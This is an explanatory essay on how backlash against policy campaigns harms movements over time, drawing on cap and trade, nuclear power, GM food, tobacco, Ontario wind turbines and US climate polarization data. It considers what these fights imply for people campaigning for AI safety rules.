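# Which backlash costs outlast a policy fight: evidence from climate, nuclear power, GM food and tobacco, and its bearing on AI safety

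## What backlash costs are, and the four policy fights

Backlash is a sharp adverse reaction to a policy change or an attempt at one. When advocates propose a law, people who expect to lose by it or dislike what it stands for organize against it, and some stay organized after the vote. Political scientists call this *countermobilization*. A group that provokes enough people by pushing for a rule may be in a worse position at its next attempt than if it had never pushed. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, face this risk if they campaign for binding rules. Fights over climate policy, nuclear power, genetically modified food and tobacco are relevant because they are old enough that we can follow what happened to the campaigners afterwards.

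A *backlash cost* is harm to a movement's later prospects caused by the opposition that one of its policy fights provoked. The *triggering fight* is the campaign, bill or rule that provoked the opposition.

A backlash cost is separate from the loss of the rule itself. Suppose a bill to limit carbon emissions expires quietly in committee. Its supporters have lost the limit and whatever it would have done for the climate, but they have no backlash cost if they can bring the bill back two years later with the same sponsors, donors and reputation. If instead the bill fails after a year of hostile advertising and angry public meetings, and their old sponsors won't return their calls when they try again, the loss of those sponsors is a backlash cost.

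A movement can also win its rule and still be harmed by the backlash. In *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019), the political scientist Eric Patashnik describes backlash as mobilization that weakens a policy's supporters and makes the policy less likely to take root and expand. He adds that backlash shapes the next round of politics even where nobody reverses the policy. One example is the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that President Obama signed in 2010. Republicans never managed to repeal it, but they gained more than 60 House seats that November, and Patashnik attributes much of that gain to anger at the law in a podcast interview, Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024).

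The "caused by" part of the definition is hard to apply. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol concludes that the failure of the American climate bill of 2009–2010 "both expressed and deepened" an imbalance of power against supporters of carbon limits. Only the deepening counts as a backlash cost, because by her account the Republican Party had been moving right since 1990, and environmentalists would have met some of its hostility even without a bill.

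Patashnik told an audience at Northwestern University that the consequences of a backlash "can outlast the shocks that caused the backlash" (The Daily Northwestern, *Eric Patashnik talks politics in a partisan world*, 2024). He said this happens "sometimes", which leaves open which consequences last.

Five kinds of backlash cost might outlast a policy fight. A cause can become partisan, so that voters associate it with one party and members of the other party reject it for that reason alone. Its vocabulary can become stigmatized, as when consultants, by Skocpol's account, urged environmentalists after 2010 to talk even more about "green jobs" and foreign oil and to avoid mentioning global warming. Campaigners can lose access, meaning the ability to get a hearing, a sponsor or a vote from legislators and officials. Donors can retreat after a defeat, leaving the cause as a whole with less money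 (donors who move the same money to a different strategy have not retreated). And a movement can lose credibility, most plausibly when it wins a restriction that people later regret.

### What provokes countermobilization

Many laws impose costs and pass without much opposition. In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) links backlash to policies that impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements to which people are strongly attached. The health law did much of this at once. In the interview, Patashnik says that it threatened people with a tax penalty if they went without insurance, and that its new standards led insurers to cancel some existing plans. It also lowered what Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid doctors and hospitals. Although the law made no direct cut to Medicare, many people feared for the program.

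But a grievance gives opponents only a motive. They also need an opportunity and means, such as money, members and some knowledge of how Congress works. For Patashnik, the opportunity depends largely on whether outside allies see a gain for themselves in amplifying the complaint. The American system offers many opportunities. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of *Countermobilization*, the book argues that the system has so many places to contest a policy that a group can look among them for an official it can persuade.

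Polarization gives a policy's original opponents an ally. When one party makes a measure its signature policy and the other rejects it entirely, the opposing party has the staff, money and regular election campaigns to keep the dispute going long after the original opponents would have tired of it. Its leaders benefit because the dispute rallies their voters and draws attention away from splits within the party. Patashnik adds two slower causes of backlash. Decades of social change have left some Americans feeling like strangers in their own country, and a larger federal government affects more groups, some of which resent it.

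Patashnik's evidence that backlash has spread comes from a database of more than 2,000 *New York Times* articles about backlash since 1960. In the 1960s the articles are mostly about civil rights, but in recent decades they cover almost every domestic subject, from education to trade. They also reflect changes in how readily journalists use the word, so they are weak evidence on their own. Patashnik claims only that backlash now occurs over many more subjects, not that it is fiercer than in the 1960s. If he is right about parties, fights from less polarized decades may understate how long a backlash lasts now, which is a reason for caution with the nuclear and tobacco cases.

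Scholars disagree about how much of this should be called backlash. SoRelle doubts that the term is useful for patients complaining about the cost of their insurance plans, or for an interest group lobbying to protect its income, because older theories already predict that people with concentrated costs will fight. She suggests keeping the word for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Theorising backlash politics*, set different criteria: the objective must be retrograde (a return to an earlier state of affairs), the goals or tactics must be out of the ordinary, and the matter must have reached mainstream public debate. A cigarette maker's advertising campaign against a tax would probably not meet these criteria.

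The broad definition works better for counting costs. A movement loses its Senate sponsor just the same whether the people who frightened him off feared for their status or their refinery profits. But SoRelle's objection has some force. If all counter-lobbying is backlash, then nearly every policy fight produces backlash, so its presence doesn't prove lasting harm. Proving that requires finding harm in a later round.

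### Cap and trade, 2009–2010

Cap and trade limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. In 2007 a group of large companies and environmental organizations launched the US Climate Action Partnership to get such a system through Congress. Both Barack Obama and John McCain favored versions of it in the 2008 presidential race. The House bill, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, aimed to cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050, according to *Climate Change and Clean Energy* by the League of Conservation Voters (LCV). The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*.

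The opposition, already strong, then grew quickly. During the summer recess, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, harangued Democratic members at town hall meetings over both the climate bill and the health bill, while well-funded advertisers tried to sway the senators who would vote next. One compromise after another failed in the Senate. According to EESI's *Senate drops plans for climate bill*, the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on a comprehensive bill on July 22, 2010, because he lacked the 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Senator John Kerry said they did not have a single Republican.

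Patashnik argues that this backlash contributed to the Democrats' losses in November 2010 and stalled federal climate policy for nearly a decade. The first claim is hard to test, since the same voters were also angry about the health law and the economy was bad. Skocpol attributes the bill's failure partly to the 60-vote rule and to regional divisions among Democrats, neither of which the campaign created. More relevant here, she argues that the push "did much to provoke and mobilize fierce enemies" and left them with more political clout for later battles. When Democrats next passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, they relied mainly on subsidies. In early 2024, Patashnik described this as a lesson learned, because subsidies give ordinary people less to be angry about. Congress cut back many of those subsidies in July 2025, so switching to subsidies offered less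 protection than it had seemed to.

### Nuclear power from the 1970s

With nuclear power, the roles were reversed. Governments and utilities moved first, planning large numbers of reactors, and the movement for restriction was the countermobilization, organized by local residents and environmental groups. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), Rucht wrote that probably no new technology had ever met such widespread and tenacious opposition.

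*Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb's comparison of 18 industrial democracies up to 1986, found that opponents of nuclear power used much the same mixture of site occupations, lawsuits, marches and petitions from country to country. Austria completed a reactor at Zwentendorf in 1978, but opponents won a referendum that year that kept it from starting. In the United States, Rhode Island restricted new reactors in 1974 and California in 1976, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) counts twelve more states that followed. Almost half of these states have since lifted their limits. The first restrictions came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, and well before the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, so those accidents hardened an opposition that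 already existed. The opposition did not win everywhere, and France kept building reactors.

How much campaigners contributed to the outcome is disputed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which advocates nuclear power, names the lack of a federal site for nuclear waste as a primary reason for the state limits, alongside safety fears, cost overruns and public opposition. Kolb reports that some scholars doubt whether protest caused the cuts in national nuclear programs at all. He argues that it did contribute, in different ways in different countries, and that its success depended on public opinion, divisions within the elite and how open a country's institutions were. He also expects that keeping nuclear power out of a country was easier than getting rid of it, because a government with running reactors has already invested in them. Denmark, Ireland and Norway, where campaigners mobilized while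 nuclear power was still a plan, never built a commercial plant.

### GM food in Europe and the United States

GM food is food from genetically modified organisms (GMOs), whose genes were altered by laboratory methods. The first American shipments of modified soybeans reached European ports in 1996. The timing was bad for the seed companies, because a few months earlier the British government had admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and consumer groups campaigned against the imports, and by 1999 several large supermarket chains were taking GM ingredients out of their own products. The European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. It then resumed approvals under strict labelling and tracing rules, and in 2015 it let member states ban cultivation on their own territory, which most of them did. As with nuclear reactors,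 the campaigners were responding to something that companies and regulators had already begun.

American campaigners asked for less, only a label, and did worse. California voters narrowly rejected mandatory labelling in 2012 after food and seed companies heavily outspent its supporters, and voters in Washington State and Oregon rejected it in 2013 and 2014. Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law, which took effect in July 2016. Within weeks Congress overrode it with a national disclosure rule that let companies put the information behind a scannable code. This was preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. The campaigners got a federal mandate, but it was much weaker than Vermont's.

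### Tobacco, 1998–2009

In 1997 state attorneys general and the cigarette companies negotiated a national settlement that needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain turned it into a tougher bill, which would have raised the price of a pack by $1.10 over five years and given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and ran a large advertising campaign that presented the bill as a tax on working people. On June 17 its supporters got 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and the Senate sent the bill back to committee.

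This looks much like the failure of cap and trade twelve years later. Both involved an imposed loss, an industry with money, and a Senate majority smaller than 60, but what followed was different. In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed with 46 states to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that existing law gave the FDA no authority over tobacco, public-health groups went back to Congress for that authority. The Senate passed a law granting it by 79 votes to 17, and Obama signed it on June 22, 2009, four days before the House passed Waxman-Markey. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported the law, while its main rivals opposed it. A company that fights a rule over money may later find that some version of the rule suits it, but there is no obvious equivalent for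 a voter who fights a rule over identity.

### Who won, and where the stigma fell

| Fight | Who sought restriction | Who won | On whom the stigma fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap and trade, US, 2009–2010 | Environmental groups, some large companies, Democratic leaders | Opponents of the bill | The policy and its advocates |
| Nuclear power, from the 1970s | Local residents, environmental groups | The campaigners in many countries and US states, though not in France | The technology and its builders |
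| GM food, Europe from the late 1990s, US in the 2010s | Environmental and consumer groups | The campaigners in Europe; mixed in the US | The technology and the seed companies |
| Tobacco, US, 1998–2009 | Public-health groups, state attorneys general | The industry in 1998, the public-health groups in 2009 | The cigarette companies |

Only the first row describes a clear defeat for the people who wanted the rule. In the fights over nuclear power and GM food, supporters of restriction mostly won, and the lasting damage fell on reactor builders and seed companies. The long stigma on nuclear power is therefore not evidence that campaigning for restrictions is dangerous for the campaigners. We can still learn something from these two fights about how long a technology stays stigmatized, and about what happens to campaigners' credibility if their victory later looks like a mistake. They can't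 show how a movement recovers from defeat, because the campaigners mostly won.

The evidence on how long the costs of losing last comes from two defeats, the climate bill and the vote that tobacco campaigners lost eleven years before they got their law. The opposing party took up the fight as its own in one case and mostly didn't in the other. With only two defeats to compare, and many other differences between them, any estimate will be rough.

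## How to tell a lasting cost from a passing one

A harm to a movement is a backlash cost only if the movement would have done better without the fight. To judge that, we have to compare what happened with a history in which nobody introduced the bill that started the fight and everything else went on as it did. Researchers call this imagined history the *counterfactual*, and it is easy to confuse with the situation before the fight. Suppose 50 percent of voters supported a carbon limit before a bill, and 50 percent still supported it two years after the bill failed. If support had been climbing by three points a year, it would have reached 56 percent without the fight, so the fight lowered support by six points. If support had been falling by three points a year, the fight seems to have helped.

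### Other causes that look like backlash

A confounder here is another cause that changes the outcome at about the same time as the fight. The American climate bill of 2009–2010 had several. The Republican Party had long been moving to the right. There was a recession, and people who fear for their jobs may care less about distant dangers, though pollsters dispute how much this mattered for climate. There was also a new president, and some voters turn against whatever a president from the other party supports, whether or not anyone campaigns for it.

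The hardest confounder to remove is general polarization. If Democrats and Republicans are drifting apart on guns, immigration and taxes, they will probably drift apart on climate too, with or without a climate bill. So even if the partisan gap (the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a survey question) widens after a particular fight, the fight may not be the cause.

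### Designs that handle them

An *interrupted time series* accounts for existing trends. The researcher takes many readings from before the event, extends their trend line past it, and measures how far the later readings fall from that line. This needs a long series, and it fails if something else happened in the same month. A shorter version uses surveys that were already under way when news broke, and compares people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after. It removes slow trends almost entirely, because little else changes in a few days, but it can't show what people think three years later. *No Backlash to Value-Aligned Policies*, a preprint on major recent American immigration reforms, uses this shorter version.

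Comparing an issue with others helps separate polarization caused by a backlash from a general rise in polarization. If the partisan gap on climate grew by 20 points over some period while the average gap on a dozen other issues grew by 14, only the remaining six points could be due to a climate backlash. This subtraction can remove too much, though. The climate and health bills drew the same protesters, so anger about one could have widened the gap on the other. The same method, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, can be used to compare states that pass a law with neighbors that don't.

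In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to read about a policy and others to read about something else. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a recession or a new president can't explain a difference between them. But reading one news story is much milder than living through a year of hostile advertising. In a natural experiment, researchers study real exposure in a case where something unrelated to politics, such as the weather, determined who was exposed.

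### Studies that looked for mass backlash

The best-known experiments on backlash concern gay rights. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), Bishin, Hayes and colleagues tested the common warning that courts would turn the public against gay people if they legalized same-sex marriage too soon. They define backlash as a "large, negative, and enduring shift in opinion" after an event that threatens the status quo. This definition is narrower than a backlash cost because it leaves out donors, legislators and organized opponents.

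*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) summarizes an online experiment with 2,402 people. Each person read one of four invented news stories, which described a state court legalizing gay marriage, the legislature legalizing it, a gay pride parade or, for comparison, gun control. Participants then said how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them. Readers of the gay-rights stories were no more hostile than readers of the gun control story. This was also true among evangelical Christians and people who believe strongly in social hierarchy, the groups that seemed most likely to react.

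An invented story set in Oregon might be too weak to anger anyone, so the team also surveyed a new sample in the days after the Supreme Court's two rulings for gay rights in June 2013. They again found no meaningful change. The team's earlier comparison, in *Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage?* (2013), used the Court's hearings that spring, after which people seemed, if anything, to feel slightly warmer towards gay people. *Immigration and public opinion* (2021), by the same researchers, found no backlash over immigration either, though it did find modest signs that people's attitudes followed their party's leaders.

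These results are good evidence against a sudden surge of hostility but weaker evidence about hostility that builds slowly, because a sample taken within days can't detect a reaction that takes two years to develop.

The economist Brian Wheaton looked at a longer period in his working paper *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (2022) and found the opposite. He studied the amendments declaring men and women equal that many American states added to their constitutions from the 1970s. He compared how attitudes changed after passage in states that adopted one with how they changed over the same years in states that didn't. About 56 percent of men held favorable views of gender equality before passage, and the share fell by about 15 points afterwards, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?*. Wheaton found no sign that attitudes in the two groups of states were trending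 differently before passage, or that the effect faded later. The result also held when he compared only counties on either side of a state border.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Approval of gender equality was rising across the country in these years, and Wheaton estimates that the amendments set it back by about a decade relative to that rise. A before-and-after comparison of the whole country could miss this loss because of progress elsewhere. Wheaton also finds a backlash after the Supreme Court's 2015 marriage ruling in the states that had to change their laws, and a national average could miss that too.

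His result may not apply to failed bills. Men's views changed significantly more where an amendment passed than where voters rejected one after an equally vigorous campaign. Wheaton concludes that the law itself caused the backlash, because people took it as a sign of what society now approved of. If he is right, Waxman-Markey should have provoked less of this kind of backlash than it would have if it had become law. He also expects little backlash to an obscure tax rule, because it implies nothing about how people should live.

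### Wind turbines in Ontario

The clearest evidence of voters punishing a government over climate policy comes from Ontario, Canada. In 2009 the province's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which offered companies long contracts to sell wind power at a generous price and took away local councils' authority to refuse turbines. In a 2010 poll, 90 percent of respondents across the province supported wind power in their region. But more than 50 local groups organized against the turbines, and in the autumn 2011 election the Liberals fell one seat short of a majority, a result newspapers blamed on the turbines.

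Leah Stokes tested that explanation in her 2015 thesis, *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, which became a journal article the next year. It is usually hard to separate the effect of turbines from the politics of the places that accept them, but communities in Ontario couldn't refuse them, and developers chose the windiest sites. Stokes compared how the Liberal vote changed in precincts with and without turbines across three provincial elections from 2003 to 2011. Her data covered all 6,186 precincts in the 26 districts with proposed wind projects.

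The Liberal vote share fell by 4 to 5 points more where a company had proposed a turbine, and by about 10 points more where turbines were already running. The loss was detectable only within 3 kilometers. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where companies would propose turbines, and estimated a loss of about 8 points within 3 kilometers of a proposal. When she applied the same method to the 2003 election, before the turbines, she found no effect.

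She also looked at federal elections, to check whether these areas were turning against Liberals in general. If they were, the federal Liberal Party should have lost about as much support as the provincial one. It lost only 1 or 2 points near turbines, about a quarter of the provincial loss. Most voters seem to have known which government was responsible for the turbines.

Stokes estimates the total loss at about 6,050 votes, which may not have changed the result in any district. So the newspapers were probably wrong about the lost majority, though they were right that rural voters were angry. But the government froze the wind policy in 2012, likely in response to the opposition and the lost votes. The backlash directly hurt the Liberals and companies hoping to build more turbines. It also hurt the majority who wanted wind power, because officials heard more clearly from people living near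 wind projects than from supporters.

### Why both can be true

Bishin's team measured the average opinion of a broad sample, while Stokes measured votes close to turbines. By 2011 only 184 of her precincts, about 3 percent, contained a proposed or running turbine. A five-point drop in 3 percent of precincts lowers the overall average by about 0.15 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A policy can therefore leave public opinion almost unchanged while its sponsors lose votes in particular places.

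Organized opponents can also defeat a movement's allies without changing anyone's mind. In 2009 Iowa's Supreme Court legalized gay marriage, and in November 2010 voters removed three of its justices, the first to lose a retention vote in the 48 years Iowa had held them. *Elite Mobilization* (2019), a later article by Bishin's group, argues that a small number of leaders and donors produced this result, which journalists had treated as a textbook backlash. The campaign against the justices began sixteen months after the ruling. It raised $990,851 from six contributions, with about 18 percent of the money coming from inside Iowa. By comparison, the losing Democratic candidate for the US Senate that year had 1,623 donors.

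The justices' names were on the back of the ballot, which many voters normally leave blank. The campaign told religious conservatives to turn it over, and more of them apparently did. Compared with 2002, fewer voters skipped the judicial vote in counties with many evangelicals, and support for the justices fell most there. That drop in support was still linked to evangelicals after controlling for each county's vote for Obama in 2008, so general anger at the president can't fully explain it. Meanwhile, support for gay marriage in Iowa rose from about 27 percent around the time of the ruling to about 36 percent by March 2011.

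The donor figures don't settle the question, because six rich donors could have paid to stir up anger that was already widespread. The rise in support is stronger evidence, since gay-rights groups in Iowa were gaining public support at the same time as three judges lost their seats for ruling in their favor. A case like this damages a movement indirectly, because the next judge or legislator may hesitate to help, and an opinion poll would not show that.

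### Size and half-life

A large harm that fades in two years and a small one that lasts for decades are hard to compare by eye. One way is to suppose that the harm shrinks by a constant proportion each year, as a radioactive substance does. The *half-life* is the time in which it falls to half its starting size. If a cost starts at size c and has half-life h, then after t years its size is c × 2^(−t/h). Adding up the harm over every moment from the start to some horizon T gives

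total cost = (c × h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The first bracket is the total if we count forever. The second is the fraction of it that falls before the horizon. If c is in percentage points of support, the total is in point-years, so that ten points lost for one year count the same as one point lost for ten.

In a hypothetical case, one cost to a movement might be an angry campaign against it that people soon forget, and another might be a slight distrust that persists.

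| | Starting size | Half-life | Total without a horizon | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost A | 30 | 2 years | about 87 | about 71 |
| Cost B | 10 | 15 years | about 216 | about 45 |

B does two and a half times as much harm as A if all future years are counted. A does more harm over the first five years, because most of its harm comes early and most of B's comes after that. The two totals are equal at a little under eleven years.

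This matters for AI safety, where many people expect the decisive years to come soon. On that view, harm in 2045 matters little, and large short-lived costs deserve more concern than they would from people planning for the next half century. When the horizon is much shorter than the half-life, the total is roughly the starting size times the number of years, and the half-life hardly affects it. For B over five years, this approximation gives 50, while the exact total is 45.

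The sum gives every year before the horizon equal weight. If everything depends on one vote, only the harm left on that day matters. Four years after the fight, A has shrunk to 7.5 and B to about 8.3, so B is slightly worse for a vote held then, even though A has done more total harm by that point. A movement that expects one decisive vote needs to estimate the vote's date as well as a horizon.

Measured half-lives are scarce because few researchers return to the same places years later. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller 2011) did, but it tracked a reward rather than a punishment. After the German government's large relief effort for the 2002 Elbe floods, the governing party gained 7 points in the flooded areas. A quarter of that gain was left in 2005, and none by 2009. The drop by 2005 implies a half-life of about a year and a half, which would leave only 0.3 points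 by 2009, too little to notice. Anger may fade more slowly than gratitude, so this is at best a rough guide to backlash. Stokes's data stop at the 2011 election and give no half-life.

### Costs that each fight renews

The formula describes a harm that happens once and is not renewed. Many backlash costs are renewed, because opponents reopen the dispute whenever it is useful to them. Suppose that cost A grows by 30 points at each congressional election, every two years. Half of the old harm remains when the new harm is added, so the total builds up until it swings between 60 just after an election and 30 just before the next one. Someone who measured it just before each election would get about 30 every time and might call the cost permanent, although each addition still has a half-life of two years.

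German wind power suggests that the backlash to each new project can also grow over time. Stegmaier and Krause (2024) found that when a turbine first became visible from people's homes, the Green Party's vote didn't change significantly in elections from 1998 to 2009, but fell considerably in those from 2013 to 2021. The losses were especially large in rural regions and where opponents had organized, according to Leipziger Zeitung's *When wind turbines become visible* (2026), while letting residents invest in the projects seemed to soften the reaction. Because the study measured reactions to newly visible turbines, it doesn't show how long anger at any one turbine lasted, but it does show that a policy can start to lose its supporters votes after years in which it seemed safe.

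Organizations help to renew a cost because they survive between fights. The Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, helped push for state laws against gay marriage in 1996 and worked against the Iowa judges fourteen years later. To do that, it had to keep its staff, donors and mailing lists, even if the public's anger faded in between.

A brief public reaction can also lead to a lasting decision. By the next election, Ontario's Liberals might have won back the 6,050 votes they had lost, but the freeze on wind power would have stayed until some government lifted it. How long this kind of harm lasts depends on how hard the decision is to reverse, so a measured half-life of public anger would be misleading.

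A quiet spell, when neither side is campaigning, is the best time to tell whether repeated fights are renewing a harm or it is just fading slowly. If the harm shrinks and then returns with the next bill, the fights are renewing it. A movement can try to create a quiet spell by waiting, but its opponents have to stop campaigning too, and a party that wins votes with the issue has little reason to.

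## Partisan identity: climate compared with the other three fights

American environmental policy once had support from both parties. In 1970 the Senate passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, with no votes against. In 1990 the House voted 401 to 25 to strengthen the law again, and Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, was one of the bill's cosponsors. In 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to ridicule global warming. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber 2017), which recounts this history, reports that by 2013 the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress were more than 70 points apart on the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard, which rates members from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes.

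Voters in different parties also moved further apart on climate. Pollsters have asked voters the same climate questions for 25 years, so we can track this division more closely than any other effect of backlash.

### How an issue becomes a party marker

The process starts when leaders take sides, and on climate they did so well before a carbon bill had any chance of passing. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) traces the organized opposition to the early 1990s, when conservative foundations and think tanks, with support from oil and coal companies, began to dispute the evidence for global warming. They were reacting to the rise of international environmental policy, symbolized by the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders took up the attack on climate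 science. By 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty with binding limits on emissions, the best-known American advocate of climate action was a Democratic vice president, Al Gore.

Most voters learn where leaders stand from the news. A *party cue* is a signal from a party's leaders that voters use to infer what to think. Reporters now pass on more of these cues because politicians appear in more of their stories. About a third of news stories mentioned politicians in the late 1970s, and about two-thirds did by 2016, according to *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. In climate stories, the share rose from about a quarter around the time of the Kyoto Protocol to more than half in 2014.

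Hardly any voters have time to check a climate model, so they infer their own side's view from what politicians say. A Democrat who hears Democratic leaders warn about warming tends to believe them. A Republican may follow Republican leaders, but may also move away from a position because Democrats hold it. A signal from the other party is called an *out-group cue*. Guber describes how such cues turned climate from a "hard" issue, which seems to demand technical expertise, into an "easy" one, on which people react quickly and out of loyalty.

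If voters form their views this way, people who follow the issue closely should disagree more, because they have heard more cues. McCright and Dunlap found this pattern in Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats who said they understood global warming very well, 79 percent believed that its effects had already begun, compared with 62 percent of other Democrats. Among Republicans the difference ran the other way, at 37 percent and 44 percent. Democrats with a college degree were 19 points more likely to believe this than Democrats without one, while the gap among Republicans was only 5 points. These are correlations, and people who claim to understand an issue very well may just be firmer partisans. But the pattern is evidence against the idea that Republicans doubted global warming because nobody had explained it to them.

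Candidates adapt to what their voters now expect. By 2002, Guber notes, consultants were coaching Republicans on how to oppose climate measures without offending the public. Later, supporting such measures became riskier for a Republican than opposing them, and in 2010 primary voters removed some of the few remaining Republicans who backed carbon limits. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counted 182 members of the 2015–2016 Congress, all Republicans, who denied global warming or questioned the human role in it.

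After candidates have adapted, a party's leaders send voters a more uniform cue than before. Each new bill puts those leaders back in the news, and voters hear the cue again. Partisan identity is therefore probably a backlash cost that every fight renews.

### The climate gap since 2001

In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans attributed the rise in the earth's temperature mainly to human pollution. In March 2026 the shares were 90 and 28 percent, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The partisan gap grew from 20 points to 62.

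National averages look quite different, and taken alone would suggest that the climate movement had recovered from its defeat. The share of adults who worried a great deal about global warming fell from 41 percent in 2007 to 25 percent in 2011, then rose to 45 percent by 2017 and was 44 percent in 2026. If the fall was a backlash cost, its half-life was less than six years. But the fall may have been partly an ordinary swing, since worry had been almost as low in 2004, when Congress was not close to passing a carbon limit. The share who believed that humans cause global warming also fell, from 61 percent in 2001 to 50 percent in 2010, before rising to 64 percent in 2026.

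But the recovery happened among Democrats and independents. Between 2009–2016 and the period since 2017, the average share who told Gallup they worried a great deal rose from 49 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 29 to 45 percent among independents. Among Republicans it fell from 15 to 11 percent, with a record low of 6 percent in 2026. So the gap between Democrats and Republicans widened from 34 to 58 points while the country became more worried overall.

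The Pew Research Center words its question differently and finds less agreement that human activity is warming the earth, but a similar partisan gap. It offers people three statements about the earth's temperature and also lets them say they aren't sure. In March 2026, 48 percent of adults chose the statement attributing warming to human activity, compared with Gallup's 64 percent. *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (Branch, 2026) reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans chose it, a gap of 54 points. The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016.

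Some of the change may come from people switching parties without changing their minds about climate. If Republicans who worry about warming start calling themselves independents, the share of Republicans who worry falls even though nobody worries less. This would still be a problem for a movement that needs Republican votes in Congress, because the people who remain in the party choose its candidates.

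The yearly figures help to date the change. They come from the question of whether the effects of global warming have already begun. McCright and Dunlap give the figures up to 2010, and Gallup gives the 2026 figures.

| Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| 2005 | 64 | 41 | 22 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 33 |
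| 2009 | 68 | 32 | 36 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

The parties were already far apart on climate when the House voted on cap and trade, and they moved at different times. Up to 2008 the gap grew mostly because Democrats became more convinced, rising 15 points while Republicans fell 7. Republicans then fell another 13 points in two years. Sixteen years later Republicans were at almost the same level as in 2010, so the gap's growth after 2010 came from Democrats again, at least judging only by the endpoints.

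McCright and Dunlap describe the years after the Kyoto conference as a dormant period, when the issue dropped down the national agenda and most fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking the science. After that period, in 2001, the parties were only 11 points apart. Either the Kyoto fight had done the movement little damage among Republican voters or much of the damage had already faded.

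### Whose cues moved Republican voters

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic leaders drove Republican voters away from climate science. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into yearly (1986 to 2014) and quarterly (2001 to 2014) measures of climate skepticism. They also used software to classify news coverage and track how often it carried cues from each party, along with other possible causes of skepticism. Skepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, both among Republicans and in the public as a whole.

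In their essay, Merkley and Stecula add that Democratic cues tended to come before the rise in Republican skepticism. This makes it less likely that Democrats were responding to skeptics, but it can't rule out that something else caused both. So they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Republicans who saw a message in which Democratic politicians endorsed climate science expressed more skepticism afterwards.

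They think Democrats mattered more because their messages were more frequent and more consistent. Since the 1990s, between 90 and 100 percent of Democratic messages in climate news have supported the science or action on it. Democrats at times appeared in more than half of climate stories, while Republican messages recently appeared in less than a tenth. Republican leaders were also less consistent, and during George W. Bush's presidency under 20 percent of their messages cast doubt on the science.

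Gore is the main example. Around the time his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavorable opinion of him. In 2007 he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate and more than half of those on Fox News, the leading conservative channel.

If Merkley and Stecula are right, a movement can pay this cost without proposing a bill. A famous ally from one party is enough.

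The yearly figures don't fit the story about Gore very well. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun rose from 41 percent in 2005 to 46 percent in 2007, when Gore was very prominent, and fell sharply only between 2008 and 2010. Cues may take time to work, and Merkley and Stecula used many more survey questions than this one. But Republican leaders were also becoming more hostile to climate action during those later years, which is a simpler explanation for their voters' shift. By the Breakthrough Institute essay's count, over 40 percent of Republican messages opposed climate science or climate policy during Obama's second term.

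Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. How much news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. In the 1990s, before journalists presented climate as a partisan issue, conservatives who paid attention to politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. The United States was the only country Tesler examined where interest in politics predicted both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

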